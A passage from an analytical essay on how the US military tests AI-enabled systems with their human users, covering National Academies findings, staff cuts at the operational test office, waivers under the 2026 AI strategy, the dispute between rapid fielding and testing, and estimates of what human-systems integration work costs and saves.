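In 2021 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland held a workshop on testing AI. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* records the participants' complaint that AI developers often treat the human as "an afterthought" or as something that limits the machine's performance. The participants were invited specialists, who might be expected to think their subject deserves more attention.

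A National Academies committee reached a similar view of the US Air Force. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for setting and assessing measures of human-systems integration, and that its AI projects improvised their own test procedures. Yet the committee considered Air Force testers especially good at evaluating how people work with piloted aircraft, so the service had relevant expertise that it was not applying to AI. The committee also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to fix AI testing across the department.

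Some of these findings are out of date. The committee noted that the Pentagon's operational test office had published no formal guidance on AI, but that office's manual took effect in December 2024. The committee also found that existing approaches to designing trustworthy AI do not consider the people who interact with it. That was too sweeping even in 2023, because Tate had included those people in the definition of trustworthiness two years earlier.

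*User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) is the nearest thing to an audit. It scores ten military software programmes on their attention to human factors. Programmes that used newer, faster ways of buying software generally scored higher, partly because the score gives credit for how a programme buys its software. A more informative finding is that programmes with better processes also tended to have better outcomes, such as fewer reported usability problems. But ten programmes is a very small sample, the scores rest on public sources, and new programmes have had less time to attract bad reports. Ratanaphruks also works as a strategy consultant to defence contractors.

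Ratanaphruks blames contracts for much of the neglect. If a contract doesn't require human factors work, a company that includes it risks losing to a cheaper bid. Adopting the HRL scale could change this. Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, told the conference panel that contractors will follow it "because it's going to be put on their contracts". The defence authorization act also requires the department to report the human readiness of every major programme, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). HFES lobbied for that provision. If the reports become public, they could provide the missing count.

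### Fewer testers, changing rules

The Pentagon adopted the scale while cutting the staff who could check it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons, to 46 people, about half its previous size. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield. The Pentagon says the cuts save money.

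Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, reports that the department as a whole eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and that a watchdog found it had not assessed the effects. That total doesn't show how many HSI specialists left. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, provides more direct evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, linked staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Suitability includes whether people can operate and maintain a system. Because the shortfalls are undocumented, users are less likely to know about them, even if the weapons are no worse than before.

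The Pentagon has scrapped its public weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Ratanaphruks relied partly on those reports to judge outcomes, so outsiders doing a similar study of newer programmes would have less evidence.

The rules for buying weapons have changed as well. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university, records that a new requirements process replaced the old one, JCIDS, in January 2026. That month the Pentagon's AI strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are set by law. The strategy calls for the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

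The main HSI rules are still formally in place. In September 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included instruction 5000.95 on HSI, unchanged since April 2022, and the general instructions on engineering and testing. A higher-level directive, quoted on the department's HSI page, requires HSI planning to begin early in a programme. Given the board's powers, a reviewer should ask which of these requirements still apply to the programme under review. The board has no power over requirements that Congress has written into law, including the HRL reports.

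HFES's *Proposed Standard*, if adopted, would be more specific, covering methods and measures for testing AI systems together with their users, particularly in high-risk work.

### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay does harm too. While testers perfect the mine-hunting aid, ships without it may miss mines that an imperfect version would have found. Some support comes from the National Academies committee, which warned that treating AI requirements like those for traditional hardware would probably cause needless delays. It also said that AI improves through rapid feedback from its users. The Pentagon's information systems agency says its new way of buying technology is already "slashing" delivery times, according to Carvalho (2026), in *DISA's acquisition reforms answer Secretary Hegseth's call for speed and agility*. But delivery times don't measure whether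 the technology helps anyone.

Those who want more testing say that the time saved is lost when people can't use the equipment. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describes an Army system whose problems stemmed partly from incomplete analyses of users' tasks and poor usability of its main functions. There was also no requirement that a soldier be able to carry it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of old barriers overdue but worry about the 30-day deadline. They argue that if nobody has determined how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and then work around it.

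The history of the Army's DCGS-A intelligence system supports both sides. The system began under the older, slower rules, and soldiers frustrated by its poor usability preferred commercial tools. Ratanaphruks finds that the problems largely went away after the Army adopted modern software methods and a new vendor that paid more attention to users. Slow procurement had not protected those users, but the remedy involved working with them more.

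Early fielding is a reasonable way to improve a planning tool if somebody will notice its errors and can reverse them, but it is a poor way to discover missed mines, which may stay hidden until a ship hits one.

A 30-day deadline also leaves more time for testing than either side tends to suggest. The trial described earlier, with 25 operators and realistically rare errors, takes 250 operator-hours, or ten hours each. The navy could run it in a week if the sonar images, simulator and volunteers were ready before the new software arrived. Preparing them takes months and needs permanent staff, so cutting testers can make fast testing harder.

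### What the work costs and saves

Advocates of HSI often argue that it pays for itself. HFES cites estimates, from sources dated 1992 and 1996, that changing a system costs up to 60 to 100 times more once the design is final. It also cites research attributing 60 to 90 percent of accidents to human error, and a review putting operations and support at 63 percent of the lifetime cost of major military systems. The last two figures show that there is a lot of harm and spending to reduce, but not how much HSI reduces them.

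The financial case for early crew trials depends heavily on the cost multiplier. Suppose that trials before the design freeze cost $600,000, and that each fault they reveal costs $20,000 to fix at that stage. If the same fault would cost 60 times as much to fix later, finding one saves $1.18 million, which more than pays for the trials. If it would cost only five times as much, each fault found saves $80,000, and the trials must find at least eight to pay for themselves.

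For software, the lower multiplier may be more accurate. In 2016, Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no evidence that faults generally took more effort to fix when developers dealt with them later. But their data cover programmers' effort, and a late change to the mine-hunting aid could also mean retraining every crew and repeating the sea trials.

Estimates of the total return are weaker still. In a widely cited estimate from the 1990s, the Army credited HSI work on the Comanche helicopter with avoiding about $3.3 billion in costs, for an investment of about $75 million. That is a return of 44 to 1, but most of the savings were forecast for a fleet that was never built, because the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004.

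A better estimate would come from comparing similar programmes that did different amounts of this work, and tracking their redesign costs, accidents and usage for several years. The human readiness reports that Congress has ordered could identify the programmes. The Pentagon would also have to record what happened to each programme, including those whose users quietly went back to the old equipment.
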